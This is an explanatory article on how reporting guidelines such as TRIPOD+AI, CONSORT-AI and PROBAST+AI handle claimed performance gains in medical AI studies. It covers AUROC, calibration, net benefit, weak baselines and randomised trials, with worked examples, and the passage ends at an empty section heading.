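# Reporting standards for claimed gains in medical AI studies: TRIPOD+AI, CONSORT-AI and comparisons against weak baselines

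## What a claimed gain is and which studies report one

A clinical prediction model takes facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure or a scan, and returns the probability that the patient has a disease now or will suffer some event later. Doctors have long used simple models known as risk scores. Machine learning has made new models quick to build, and researchers publish thousands a year, often many for the same purpose. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) cites more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 300 for predicting cardiovascular disease. Very few models reach routine practice. With so many available, researchers usually have to argue that a new model beats an older model, a clinical score or doctors. Two reporting guidelines list what they should disclose when they make that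 argument. TRIPOD+AI covers studies of prediction models, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials of AI interventions.

Suppose a team reports that adding a CT scan to a model built on blood tests raised its AUROC from 0.80 to 0.84. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the most common measure of how well a model tells sick patients from healthy ones. The difference of 0.04 is the gain, and the blood-test model is the baseline. Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, found a similar median gain, 0.042, across 127 studies that compared a model combining several kinds of data with a model using only one. Before believing the claim, a reader needs to know what the baseline was, which patients the team tested both models on and how uncertain the 0.04 is. AUROC doesn't measure whether the gain would change anyone's care.

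### What AUROC, calibration and net benefit measure

AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the disease than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the new model ranks 84 of every 100 such pairs correctly, compared with 80 for the baseline. What counts as a good value depends on the field. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) notes that 0.8 might be high in a field with strong predictors, while 0.6 might be high where prediction is hard.

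AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, which is its main weakness. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though relying on the model would then steer women at extremely high risk away from the advanced surgery they need.

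Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk will turn out to have the disease. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91, which most people would call excellent, but 23% more women had cancer than the model had predicted. Researchers usually check calibration by plotting observed against predicted risk, because the average predicted risk can be accurate even when the model overstates high risks and understates low ones.

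A predicted risk matters in the clinic only if someone acts on it. The decision threshold is the probability at or above which doctor and patient take some action, such as a referral, a biopsy or more extensive surgery. Choosing a threshold means weighing the harm of missing disease against the harm of unnecessary action. For ADNEX, clinicians often recommend 10%, which treats missing a cancer as nine times as bad as operating too aggressively on a benign tumour, and so accepts up to nine needless advanced operations for every woman whose cancer gets the right surgery. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range anywhere from 5% to 40%, so they disagree considerably about how bad one mistake is relative to the other.

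Net benefit turns this weighing into a single number:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of true positives (patients with the disease whom the model flags), FP is the number of false positives (patients without it whom the model flags), n is the total number of patients and t is the threshold. The fraction t/(1 − t) is the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. At a threshold of 10%, it is 1/9.

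At that threshold ADNEX flagged 414 women with cancer and 164 without, so its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9), or 0.44. The alternatives that need no model are to give advanced surgery to nobody or to everybody. Giving it to nobody has a net benefit of zero. Giving it to all 894 women would catch all 434 cancers but mean 460 needless operations, for a net benefit of 0.43. ADNEX's advantage of about 0.014 is equivalent to sparing 13 in every 100 women needless advanced surgery without missing a single cancer. That is a real benefit, though probably smaller than most readers would expect from an AUROC of 0.91. It is small because about half of these women had cancer and, with a threshold as low as 10%, operating on everyone is already a fairly good policy. How much a gain in AUROC improves decisions therefore depends on the threshold, how common the disease is and calibration.

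### Baselines, test patients and uncertainty

The baseline is whatever the authors measure the gain against. It may be another model, a clinical score, a group of clinicians or usual care, and in a randomised trial it is the control arm. The size of the gain depends heavily on this choice, since adding the same scan improves a good model less than a poor one. A weak baseline performs worse than the best alternative available with the same data or in the same clinic.

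The choice of test patients matters just as much. A model fitted to a small group of patients learns chance patterns in that group along with real ones, which is called overfitting, and so performs better on those patients than it will on others. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues show how large the effect can be with data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They built models to predict death in hospital from four real predictors and ten columns of noise, and tested each model on the same patients it had learned from. The AUROC on the full dataset was 0.815. On small subsets, the apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was usually too high.

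Internal validation corrects for this by testing the model on patients it did not learn from, drawn from the same population. In cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into groups, fit the model on all groups but one, test it on the group left out, and repeat this for each group. In bootstrapping, they draw many random samples from the data, refit the model on each, estimate how much its performance is overstated on average, and subtract that amount. The simplest method, and often the worst, is to split the patients once at random into a training set and a test set. On a small dataset, this leaves too few patients in either set, and researchers may be tempted to keep re-splitting until they get a result they like.

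External validation means testing the finished model, without refitting it, on patients from another site, population or setting. A random split doesn't qualify, even though authors often call the two parts "independent", because both come from the same hospitals and records. Many studies draw patients from several centres (hospitals or clinics) and can use leave-one-centre-out evaluation, which falls between a random split and external validation. Researchers train on all centres but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each centre.

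Machine-learning researchers often use "validation data" to mean the data on which they tune a model's settings. Tuning is part of building the model, so TRIPOD+AI prefers the word "evaluation". A paper that calls a model "validated" may mean only that someone has run a validation study, whatever the result. Collins and colleagues consider this usage arguably misleading because performance varies between places and over time.

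The gain itself is also uncertain. Most comparisons between models are paired, meaning that both models make predictions for the same patients. The two AUROCs then tend to rise and fall together, because a test set with unusually easy patients raises both. This makes the estimated gain more precise than it would be if the two AUROCs were uncorrelated. Suppose each AUROC in the example has a standard error of 0.03, which is about what a test set of 200 patients gives when half of them have the disease. If the two estimates were uncorrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.04 would run from −0.04 to 0.12. With a correlation of 0.6, it narrows to about −0.01 to 0.09, which still includes zero.

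A reader can't work out the uncertainty in the difference between two AUROCs from their separate confidence intervals, because those intervals don't account for the correlation between the AUROCs. Researchers have to calculate an interval or a test for the difference itself. The standard choice is DeLong's test, which estimates the variance of both AUROCs and their covariance from the same patients, then divides the difference by its standard error. The bootstrap estimates the standard error by resampling. The software package described in *pROC* resamples the patients 2,000 times by default, recalculates both AUROCs each time, and uses the standard deviation of the differences as the standard error.

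### The studies in which authors claim gains

Most claims come from development studies, in which researchers build a new model and compare it with a baseline on patients from the same source. A well-done development study can show that the added data carry information the baseline lacked, but not that the advantage holds at another hospital, where scanners, patients and record-keeping differ.

An external validation study tests whether a model's performance holds up in new patients. To support a claimed gain, it has to test both the new model and the baseline on those patients. If the new model still reaches 0.84 but the baseline does too, the new model has shown no gain there.

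In a reader study, several clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the model's help, and researchers compare their accuracy. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool that looks for fractures on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. Seven radiologists took part in two rounds, each serving as their own control, so a difference between rounds couldn't come from having better radiologists in one of them. But the researchers gave them no clinical information or earlier images, which radiologists would normally want. Test conditions like these can make readers less accurate than they would be in practice.

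Only a randomised trial compares what happens to patients when clinicians use the model with what happens when they don't. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women either to breast screening in which AI sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas, or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors found before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

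The interval includes a ratio of 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI-supported screening reduced missed cancers by 12%, or at all. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 20%. It succeeded, because the upper limit of the interval, 1.18, is below 1.20. Non-inferiority isn't a gain, but it is a valuable result for a system that also reduced the radiologists' workload.

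### Complete reporting, sound design and usefulness

A paper can have complete reporting, a sound design or a useful model without having the other two. People often confuse the three, perhaps because each can be called "quality".

A study can be well reported but badly designed. A paper that plainly states that its model was tested on the same 80 patients it learned from has reported that step perfectly, but the test is badly designed. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) states that the guideline does not prescribe how to build or test a model and that its checklist is not a tool for appraising quality. Good reporting lets readers find flaws that they often couldn't detect without it.

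A separate tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), covers study design, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The evaluation questions help users judge the risk of bias, which is the potential for systematic error in the estimate of a model's performance. The error can go in either direction, but data leakage, where information from the development data gets into the test, typically makes a model look too good. A small test set instead makes the estimate imprecise, so its confidence interval is wide even if the estimate is right on average.

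A thorough test of an accurate model can still find that it wouldn't improve decisions. Riley and colleagues used data from 686 German patients to test a model that predicts the return of breast cancer within five years. It ranked patients by risk with some success (AUROC 0.71 at five years), but at any threshold below 38% it did no better than treating everyone, so a doctor who would treat at a risk of 10% gains nothing from it. Their other example was a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack. It was poorly calibrated for patients it put above 20%, overstating their risk, but it was accurate between 5% and 10%, where treatment decisions are more likely to change. At every threshold, its net benefit was higher than that of treating everyone.

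### Audits of published papers

Much of the evidence on claimed gains comes from audits, in which reviewers code a defined set of published papers against the same written questions and count the answers. Feng's audit, for example, covers 177 studies of models that combine several kinds of data. Of these, 81 came from an earlier systematic review and 96 from a random sample of the 926 records that a PubMed search returned for 2025 and 2026. The sample included records that looked irrelevant from their abstracts, since the relevant comparison often appears only in the full text. For each study, Feng picked one main comparison by a fixed rule that ignored how well the new model had scored, to avoid collecting only the most flattering results. A second reviewer, blinded to the first coding, recoded 36 studies and agreed on 89% to 100% of the evidence items.

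Other audits measure reporting by adherence, the share of applicable checklist items that a paper reports. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system so that different teams count adherence in the same way. For the reasons above, a high adherence score is not evidence that a gain is real.

Auditors work from the numbers that authors chose to report and rarely refit a model or see the patients' data. If papers with a given feature report larger gains, the feature may be responsible, or those papers may study different diseases with different data. Separating the two explanations requires rerunning the comparison on the same patients and changing one thing at a time.

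## What TRIPOD+AI requires of prediction model studies

TRIPOD+AI covers most papers claiming that a new model beats an older one, whether they develop a model, test one, or do both. The guideline is not binding in itself. In a 2025 lecture, *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence*, its first author, Gary Collins, describes reporting guidelines as "recommendations and guidance, not requirements". Many journals still ask authors to submit a completed checklist with the paper. TRIPOD+AI "requires" an item only in the sense that a paper must include it to comply with the guideline.

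### From TRIPOD 2015 to TRIPOD+AI

TRIPOD stands for Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis. The first version appeared in 11 journals in January 2015, in response to papers that left out basic facts. Collins gives the example of 228 articles that developed 408 models for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. In 70% of cases the article did not report the model itself, so nobody else could use it to make a prediction. In 12% it did not name the modelling method.

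TRIPOD 2015 dealt mainly with regression, then the usual approach. A paper can print a regression model as an equation, but a neural network's equation is too long to print, and readers sometimes can't tell which predictors a machine-learning model uses. In April 2019 the guideline's developers announced an update to cover such models.

A steering group drew up 65 candidate items from TRIPOD 2015, related guidelines such as CONSORT-AI, and reviews of published models. It then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposals anonymously, see how the others rated them and rate them again. In spring 2021, 170 people took part in the first round. Items that at least 70% of them rated as desirable or essential went through, and the steering group dropped, merged or reworded the rest. That left 59 items for the second round, which 200 people completed the following winter. In July 2022, 28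 people attended an online consensus meeting, where they discussed and voted on the 17 items that were new, reworded or still in dispute.

The *BMJ* published TRIPOD+AI in April 2024. The checklist has 27 items, many with lettered parts, for a total of 52 subitems. It replaces the 2015 checklist, which Collins and colleagues say authors should no longer use. The plus sign indicates that one checklist now covers both regression and machine learning models. Some earlier papers call the project TRIPOD-AI.

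The checklist therefore records what a large group of specialists think readers need to know. More than half of the people in the second round came from the UK or the US, and one came from Africa. Expert agreement is a reasonable basis for the list, but it isn't evidence that any particular item makes papers more reliable.

The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, distributes the 2024 version of the checklist, now also as an interactive form. The main unfinished piece is a long explanation paper with worked examples, which Collins said in October 2025 would appear in 2026. The 2015 equivalent is 73 pages long and covers only regression. For machine learning, authors have had a shorter guide, the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), which has a few bullet points on each item.

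### The 27 items

Some items apply only to studies that develop a model and others only to studies that evaluate one, but most apply to both. A paper that develops and evaluates a model has to cover every item.

| Part of the paper | Items | What authors report |
|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 1–2 | Type of study, patients and outcome; a separate 13-item checklist covers the abstract |
| Introduction | 3–4 | Clinical context, existing models, intended use and users, known health inequalities, objectives |
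| Methods | 5–17 | Data, patients, outcome, predictors, sample size, missing data, modelling, evaluation, fairness, ethical approval |
| Open science | 18 | Funding, conflicts of interest, protocol, registration, availability of data and code |
| Patient and public involvement | 19 | Any part that patients or the public played, or a statement that they played none |
| Results | 20–24 | Patient numbers and characteristics, the full model, its performance, any updating |
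| Discussion | 25–27 | Interpretation, limitations, use of the model in practice |

TRIPOD+AI requires authors to describe the sources of the development and evaluation data separately, explain why they used them, and give the dates of the data and the number and location of centres (items 5 and 6). They must also report any differences between the two datasets in setting, eligibility, outcome or predictors (item 16). With these details, a reader can tell external validation from a random split of the same records.

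Authors also report whether the people who measured the predictors knew the outcome (item 9b). This matters when the gain comes from adding a new kind of data. If a radiologist who already knows the diagnosis scores the scans, those scores may partly reflect the diagnosis. The model with the scans then looks better than it should against the baseline without them.

**Separation of training and evaluation data.** Under item 12a, authors describe how they divided the data. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* adds that they should confirm that no information leaked between the parts. One common leak occurs when a patient's scans land in both the training and test sets, because the model can then score well partly by recognising the patient. Another occurs when researchers fill in missing values using the whole dataset, so authors should confirm that they filled them in separately for the training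 and test data (item 11).

**Sample size.** Item 10 requires a justification of the study size, separately for development and evaluation. Authors who used all available data must still argue that it was enough to answer the research question. Item 21 requires reporting the number of patients and outcome events in each analysis.

If the research question is whether a new model beats an old one, the sample size justification should address the difference between them. A test set can be large enough to show that the new model's AUROC is well above 0.5 but too small to detect a gain of 0.04 over the old one. The item's wording supports this reading, but the guidance doesn't state it explicitly, so researchers could easily justify their sample size for each model separately.

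Most machine-learning methods have settings, known as hyperparameters, that researchers choose before fitting, such as the depth of a neural network. Tuning means trying many combinations and keeping the best. TRIPOD+AI requires authors to report which settings they tuned and how, along with every other step in building the model (item 12c). They must also state whether they repeated all those steps inside cross-validation or bootstrapping. If they chose the settings using all the patients and cross-validated only the final fit, every test group has already influenced the model, and the estimate of its performance is likely to be too high.

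Item 12e of TRIPOD+AI requires authors to specify all the measures and plots they used to evaluate performance and explain why they chose them. The minimum in the expanded checklist is a measure of discrimination, usually AUROC, and an assessment of calibration that includes a calibration plot. Item 12e includes net benefit only as an example. Item 23a requires authors to report the results with confidence intervals.

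No item in TRIPOD+AI explicitly requires a confidence interval for a claimed gain. Item 23a refers to "model performance estimates", and two AUROCs with an interval around each appear to satisfy it, even though those intervals don't show how uncertain the gain is. Authors must explain how they compared the models, so a careful reader can find out whether they used a suitable method such as DeLong's test.

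**Differences between hospitals.** Under item 12d, authors must describe "if and how" they handled differences in performance across clusters, which are groups of patients who share a hospital, country or study. The matching results item, 23b, begins "If examined". A paper can therefore comply if it pools patients from ten hospitals, reports one AUROC and states that it did not examine hospitals separately.

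TRIPOD+AI requires studies to report any steps taken to prevent the model from disadvantaging particular groups (item 14) and the model's performance in key subgroups, such as those defined by sex or ethnicity (item 23a). Fairness was one of the main additions to the 2015 version. Subgroup results also matter for claimed gains because an average improvement can come entirely from the largest group of patients. Estimates for small subgroups have wide confidence intervals, so it will often be unclear whether the gain extends to them.

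Item 18 of TRIPOD+AI requires authors to report where readers can find the study protocol, registration, data and analysis code, or to state that there was no protocol or registration. Item 22 covers access to the model. The expanded checklist warns against the phrase "Data available upon reasonable request" unless authors specify the conditions. These items concern disclosure, so a team that shares nothing can still comply if it explains why.

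Shared code and data are probably the best remedy for a doubtful baseline, since another team can build a stronger one and rerun the comparison. Registration and a protocol fixed in advance make it easier to detect when researchers keep adjusting their analysis until the result crosses a round number, but both are still rare in prediction research. Collins cites a study by White and colleagues that suggests some researchers do this. Among 306,888 AUROC values collected from about 97,000 abstracts, too many were just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few were just below.

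### What the checklist requires of a comparison

Item 12e is the only one of the 52 subitems that mentions comparing models. It covers the measures and plots used to evaluate performance "and, if relevant, to compare multiple models". The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* says that authors who compare their model with an existing one, or compare several of their own, should describe their methods and their criteria for judging one model superior.

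A paper can therefore comply without comparing its model with anything. It must still cite existing models in the introduction (item 3a), and the expanded checklist calls for a clear justification for developing a new model when one is already available. It should also discuss its results in light of earlier studies (item 25), so readers should learn that an older model exists even if nobody tested it on the same patients.

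When authors compare their model with a baseline, what they must report depends on the kind of baseline. Many teams build their own, for example by fitting a logistic regression to the same patients. Item 12c then applies to the baseline as fully as to the new model, so they must name the type of model, describe how they built it, including any tuning, and give a rationale. A footnote specifies that each modelling approach needs its own rationale. But a reason for using that type of model, such as "logistic regression suits a yes-or-no outcome", is enough, even if it doesn't show that the baseline is a serious competitor.

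If the baseline is a published model or clinical score, authors have to cite it and explain how they calculated its predictions (item 12g). The explanation matters because hospital records often lack some of the inputs a score needs, and crude substitutes for them may make the score look worse than it is.

If the baseline is a group of doctors, the checklist gives almost no guidance. Item 12e concerns models. Other items cover the qualifications of people who assess outcomes or measure predictors, but none covers the doctors whose judgements the model is supposed to beat, or what information those doctors had.

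No TRIPOD+AI item requires authors to include a baseline. If they include one, they have to identify it and, if they built it, describe how they tuned it. They don't have to tune it, and can report that they used the default settings. They also don't have to give it as much effort as the new model or explain why they chose it over a stronger alternative.

The separate abstract checklist calls for a brief rationale for developing or evaluating "all models", which could include the baseline. The phrase could equally mean only the models that the paper proposes or tests, and the main checklist does not require authors to justify their choice of comparator.

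### The abstract checklist applied to a claimed gain

The abstract has its own 13 items because many readers never get further. Here is an invented abstract, with the same gain of 0.04 as the earlier example:

> **Deep learning on chest CT improves diagnosis of bacterial pneumonia.** Doctors often cannot tell bacterial from viral pneumonia when a patient is admitted. We randomly split 1,000 patients from four hospitals into training and test sets. We compared a neural network using chest CT and routine blood tests with a logistic regression model using the blood tests alone. The neural network outperformed logistic regression on the test set (AUROC 0.84 versus 0.80). Adding CT improves diagnosis and could reduce unnecessary antibiotic use.

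It reads much like a real abstract, and many readers would find nothing wrong with it. Set against the checklist, it has these gaps:

| Item | What the abstract contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Title | The outcome | Whether the study develops or tests a model; which patients |
| 2. Context and rationale | The clinical problem | Why doctors need a new model |
| 3. Objectives | – | Development, evaluation or both |
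| 4. Data sources | Four hospitals | Routine records, a registry or a trial |
| 5. Eligibility and setting | Hospital admission | Which patients qualified |
| 6. Outcome | Bacterial pneumonia | – |
| 7. Model type, building steps, internal validation | Two model types and a random split | Tuning and other building steps |
| 8. Performance measures | AUROC | Any other measure the authors used |
| 9. Patients and outcome events | 1,000 patients | How many had bacterial pneumonia |
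| 10. Predictors | CT and "routine blood tests" | Which blood tests |
| 11. Performance with intervals | Two AUROCs | Confidence intervals |
| 12. Interpretation | A conclusion | – |
| 13. Registration | – | Registry and number |

The most serious gaps for the claimed gain are in items 9 and 11. Suppose the authors fill them in by reporting that half of the 1,000 patients had bacterial pneumonia, that the test set contained 200 patients, and that the AUROCs were 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90) and 0.80 (0.74 to 0.86). The abstract now satisfies both items. As in the earlier example, the interval for the difference could still run from about −0.01 to 0.09, and no item requires the authors to report it. "Outperformed" was too strong a word, as an attentive reader might now suspect.

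Filling every gap would not fix the other problem, the baseline. Only one model uses the CT scans, but the models also differ in method, since one is a neural network and the other a logistic regression. Suppose a well-tuned model using only the blood tests would have reached 0.83. CT would then have added 0.01, and most of the claimed gain would have come from comparing a carefully built model with a carelessly built one. No item in the abstract checklist would reveal this.

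The main checklist is better because item 12c would require the team to report in the full paper that it tried, say, 200 combinations of settings for the network and none for the regression. A reader who knows why that matters would become suspicious, but still would not learn that the true figure for blood tests was 0.83, because nobody fitted that model.

### Companion guidelines and PROBAST+AI

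TRIPOD+AI treats data from many hospitals briefly and refers researchers to TRIPOD-Cluster, a 19-item checklist that Debray, Collins and colleagues published in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023). They argue that researchers need to account for clustering to avoid misleading conclusions, and that doing so also lets them examine how performance varies from place to place. Both documents leave the analysis to the researchers, and a team that plans to report only a pooled AUROC has little incentive to consult TRIPOD-Cluster.

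*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts TRIPOD+AI, which was not written with these models in mind. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and which ones apply depends on the type of study and the task, such as answering patients' questions or summarising records. Because the field changes quickly, the team shortened the Delphi process and planned for a panel to consider updates every three months, so authors should cite the version they used.

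TRIPOD-LLM covers comparisons more broadly than TRIPOD+AI. Item 7e asks how performance was compared "to other LLMs, humans, and other benchmarks or standards", so doctors count as a baseline. The item applies to every study, without the words "if relevant". Other items require the name and version of each model and the process for writing prompts. Prompts matter because they can change a language model's performance considerably. If a team spends weeks refining the prompt for its own system but gives the rival a single plain question, the rival is a weak baseline, much like an untuned regression.

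TRIPOD-LLM is looser than TRIPOD+AI in one respect, because its item on results does not mention confidence intervals. The item calls for performance according to prespecified metrics or human evaluation. Like TRIPOD+AI, TRIPOD-LLM requires authors to describe a comparison but does not require the comparison to be fair.

STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers studies of the diagnostic accuracy of AI-based tests. These studies compare a test's results with a reference standard, such as a biopsy, and usually report how many sick and healthy patients the test classifies correctly. STARD-AI was still in preparation when TRIPOD+AI appeared, but Collins now recommends it alongside TRIPOD+AI. The two guidelines can overlap. A tool that labels an X-ray "fracture" or "no fracture" looks like a diagnostic test, but many such tools calculate a probability and then apply a threshold, and TRIPOD+AI also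 covers models that output a classification.

Moons and colleagues published PROBAST+AI, the tool for judging study design, in March 2025 after three Delphi rounds and a consensus meeting. Its questions fall into four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Assessors answer each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", or with "no information" if the paper doesn't report what they need. They then judge each domain as a whole, and a single "no" does not automatically mean a high risk of bias.

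Several of its analysis questions would expose an inflated gain. They cover whether the team tested the model only on the patients it learned from, whether there was evidence that the sample size was reasonable and that the team avoided data leakage, and whether any resampling repeated all the development steps each time. If a paper is poorly reported, many of the answers will be "no information", which is one practical reason the tool depends on the reporting guideline.

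PROBAST+AI assesses methods, but it mostly doesn't catch weak baselines. Assessors name a comparator model when they define the purpose of their review, but none of the 34 questions covers whether the comparator was a good choice. Moons and colleagues recommend a separate assessment for each model in a paper, so a conscientious assessor would also rate the baseline, and the baseline might still pass. In the pneumonia example, 0.80 may be a sound estimate of how well the untuned regression performs. The untuned regression is a poor model, and the misleading step is to infer the value of CT from the difference between the two models.

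*Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2026) proposes five questions that editors, reviewers and readers can use for a first look at a machine-learning paper. A short list is more likely to get used than 34 questions on each model, but it misses more problems.

### Whether complete reporting exposes a weak baseline

An obvious criticism of TRIPOD+AI is that a paper can meet every item and still claim a gain over a baseline that no competent team would have chosen. A completed checklist may even make the claim more persuasive, because readers and editors can mistake it for proof of quality.

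The guideline developers don't present a checklist as a test of quality. They argue that full reporting lets other people find a study's flaws. Collins and colleagues add that it should reduce overinterpretation of the findings and make studies easier to replicate. On this view, the checklist is not to blame when a study uses a weak baseline.

Reporting to the TRIPOD+AI standard is a good defence against flaws in what researchers did. A compliant paper shows whether an untuned regression was compared with a heavily tuned network, or whether the test set had 200 patients. But this defence depends on authors complying and on some readers looking closely enough, and reviews keep finding papers that omit key details.

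TRIPOD+AI gives much weaker protection when the flaw is something the team did not do. If the team never fitted a good model to the blood tests, it has no such model to describe, and a reader has to know the field well enough to notice the absence. The existing requirement to cite earlier models helps when the missing baseline is a published score, but not when it is a model the team could have fitted in an afternoon.

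TRIPOD+AI already requires authors to state when they have no protocol, registration or patient involvement. An item on comparators could similarly require them to name the strongest alternative available with their data and, if they did not test against it, explain why. This would still be a reporting rule, because any answer would satisfy it. Some have called for a rule on comparators in studies that combine several kinds of data.

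The main difficulty is deciding which alternative is strongest. Some diseases have dozens of published models, often with no agreement on which is best, and authors could name a convenient one. Timing is also a problem. Collins and colleagues advise authors to use the checklist early in writing, but by then they have usually finished the experiments and will not welcome learning that the baseline was poor. A question about comparators would do more good in the study protocol, before anyone has seen a result. A TRIPOD guideline for protocols, TRIPOD-P, was still in preparation in October 2025.

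## What CONSORT-AI requires of randomised trials

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is the main guideline for reporting randomised trials. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to it for trials of interventions that rely on AI.

### CONSORT and the 2020 extension

CONSORT first appeared in 1996, and its developers revised it in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The 2010 version has 25 items, such as how researchers allocated patients, how many dropped out and what harms occurred. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, cite a review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 checklist items than journals that didn't. Hopewell and colleagues concede that this doesn't prove CONSORT caused the difference.

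The 2010 CONSORT checklist has no items specific to software. In May 2019 a group of researchers searched the US trial registry for AI trials and found 316. Of these, 62 had finished and only seven had published results, two of which referred to CONSORT. The group therefore wrote its guideline before most of the trials it would apply to had finished. In *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) explain that they wanted to deal with poor reporting early, and admit that they sometimes had no completed trial to test a decision against.

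The CONSORT-AI group drew 29 candidate items from the published trials, an earlier review of deep learning in medical imaging and advice from experts. In a Delphi survey, 103 people rated the items in the first round and 91 of them in the second. In January 2020, 31 of the participants met for two days in Birmingham to vote on those items and on 12 more that survey participants had suggested. An item needed 80% support to pass. The item on poor-quality data got 77%, then 97% after the group reworded it. The group piloted the checklist with 34 people, and the *BMJ* published it in September 2020.

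The same group developed SPIRIT-AI in parallel to cover trial protocols, the plans researchers write before a trial begins. When a trial follows both guidelines, readers can check whether the outcome in the headline is the one the team chose in advance.

### The 14 items in a trial of a polyp detector

In an invented trial, a team tests a software detector for polyps, which are growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for polyps with a camera on a flexible tube. The detector analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The team randomises 1,000 patients, half to colonoscopy with the detector and half to colonoscopy without it. Doctors find at least one polyp in 30% of patients with the detector and 25% without, a gain of 5 percentage points.

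Items 1a,b (i) and (ii) require the title or abstract to state that the intervention involves AI, the type of model and its purpose, which helps people find the trial. Item 2a (i) requires the introduction to explain where the system fits in the patient's care and who its intended users are. The same detector could assist a doctor, replace a second observer or settle a disagreement between two doctors, and a gain in one role is weak evidence of a gain in another. If only specialists used it, the trial doesn't show how much it would help trainees.

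CONSORT-AI item 4a (i) repeats CONSORT's requirement to state eligibility criteria for patients, and item 4a (ii) adds criteria for the input data, such as a minimum image resolution. If a scan was taken before the trial, the team can check its quality before randomising the patient. In a colonoscopy there is no video until the procedure starts, so a patient whose video turns out to be unusable has already been randomised. Authors must then report the patient as excluded from the analysis, not from enrolment.

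The distinction matters because exclusions after randomisation can make a useless detector appear to work. In a hypothetical trial of such a detector, each arm has 400 patients with a clean bowel and 100 without. Doctors find polyps in 28% of the clean patients and 13% of the others, which makes 125 of 500, or 25%, in both arms. If the team drops the 100 unclean patients from the detector arm because the software couldn't read their video, but keeps them in the control arm, the result is 28% against 25%, an apparent gain of 3 percentage points.

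Item 5 (iii) requires authors to report how much of the input data was poor or missing, how they identified it and what they did about it, including any change to the patient's care. Liu and colleagues add that authors should report the same for the control arm where relevant, since a dirty bowel hampers a doctor too. Item 5 (ii) covers how the team acquired, selected and processed the data. If doctors picked out clips for the software to examine, the trial tested the software plus the doctors' choice of clips, and a hospital that feeds it the whole video may get a different result.

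Authors must state which version of the AI system they used (item 5 (i)), whether it is the version from the earlier studies that justified the trial, and whether it changed during the trial. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the product on sale is the one that produced the gain. Authors must also describe how they fitted the system into each site (item 4b). A detector might work only with one manufacturer's endoscopes, or need a fast connection to a remote server. If the team retrained it on local video at each hospital, a new hospital would also have to retrain it before expecting the same gain.

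The next three items are about the people using the software. Item 5 (iv) requires authors to describe any human involvement in handling the input data, and the expertise and training this took. In colonoscopy, the doctor steers the camera, so the detector can't mark a polyp behind a fold that the doctor never looked behind. This involvement is easy to overlook because the software seems to run by itself. Item 5 (v) requires authors to state the output, which could be a box, a sound or a probability that the growth is precancerous.

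Item 5 (vi) requires authors to explain how the output affected care. They might report whether doctors had to re-examine every marked area or could ignore the marks, and whether doctors followed the protocol in practice. Most of the effect on patients depends on this step, because even an accurate detector has no effect on care if doctors ignore its alarms.

Item 19 requires the results of any analysis of performance errors, or a reason for not doing one. Liu and colleagues included it because AI systems can fail in ways people wouldn't predict, and software can spread to many hospitals before anyone notices the failures. In the polyp trial, false alarms, such as the detector marking a bubble or a piece of stool, are easy to count. Missed polyps are much harder to count, because only a later review of the video or a repeat colonoscopy would reveal a polyp that both the doctor and the detector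 missed. An error analysis that counts only false alarms would still satisfy the item. Liu and colleagues also encourage investigators to compare error rates between groups of patients, but left this out of the checklist.

The last item, 25, requires authors to state whether and how others can obtain the system or its code, and under what restrictions. A company can comply by reporting that neither is available, as it can with TRIPOD+AI's items on sharing.

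### The control arm and the sample size

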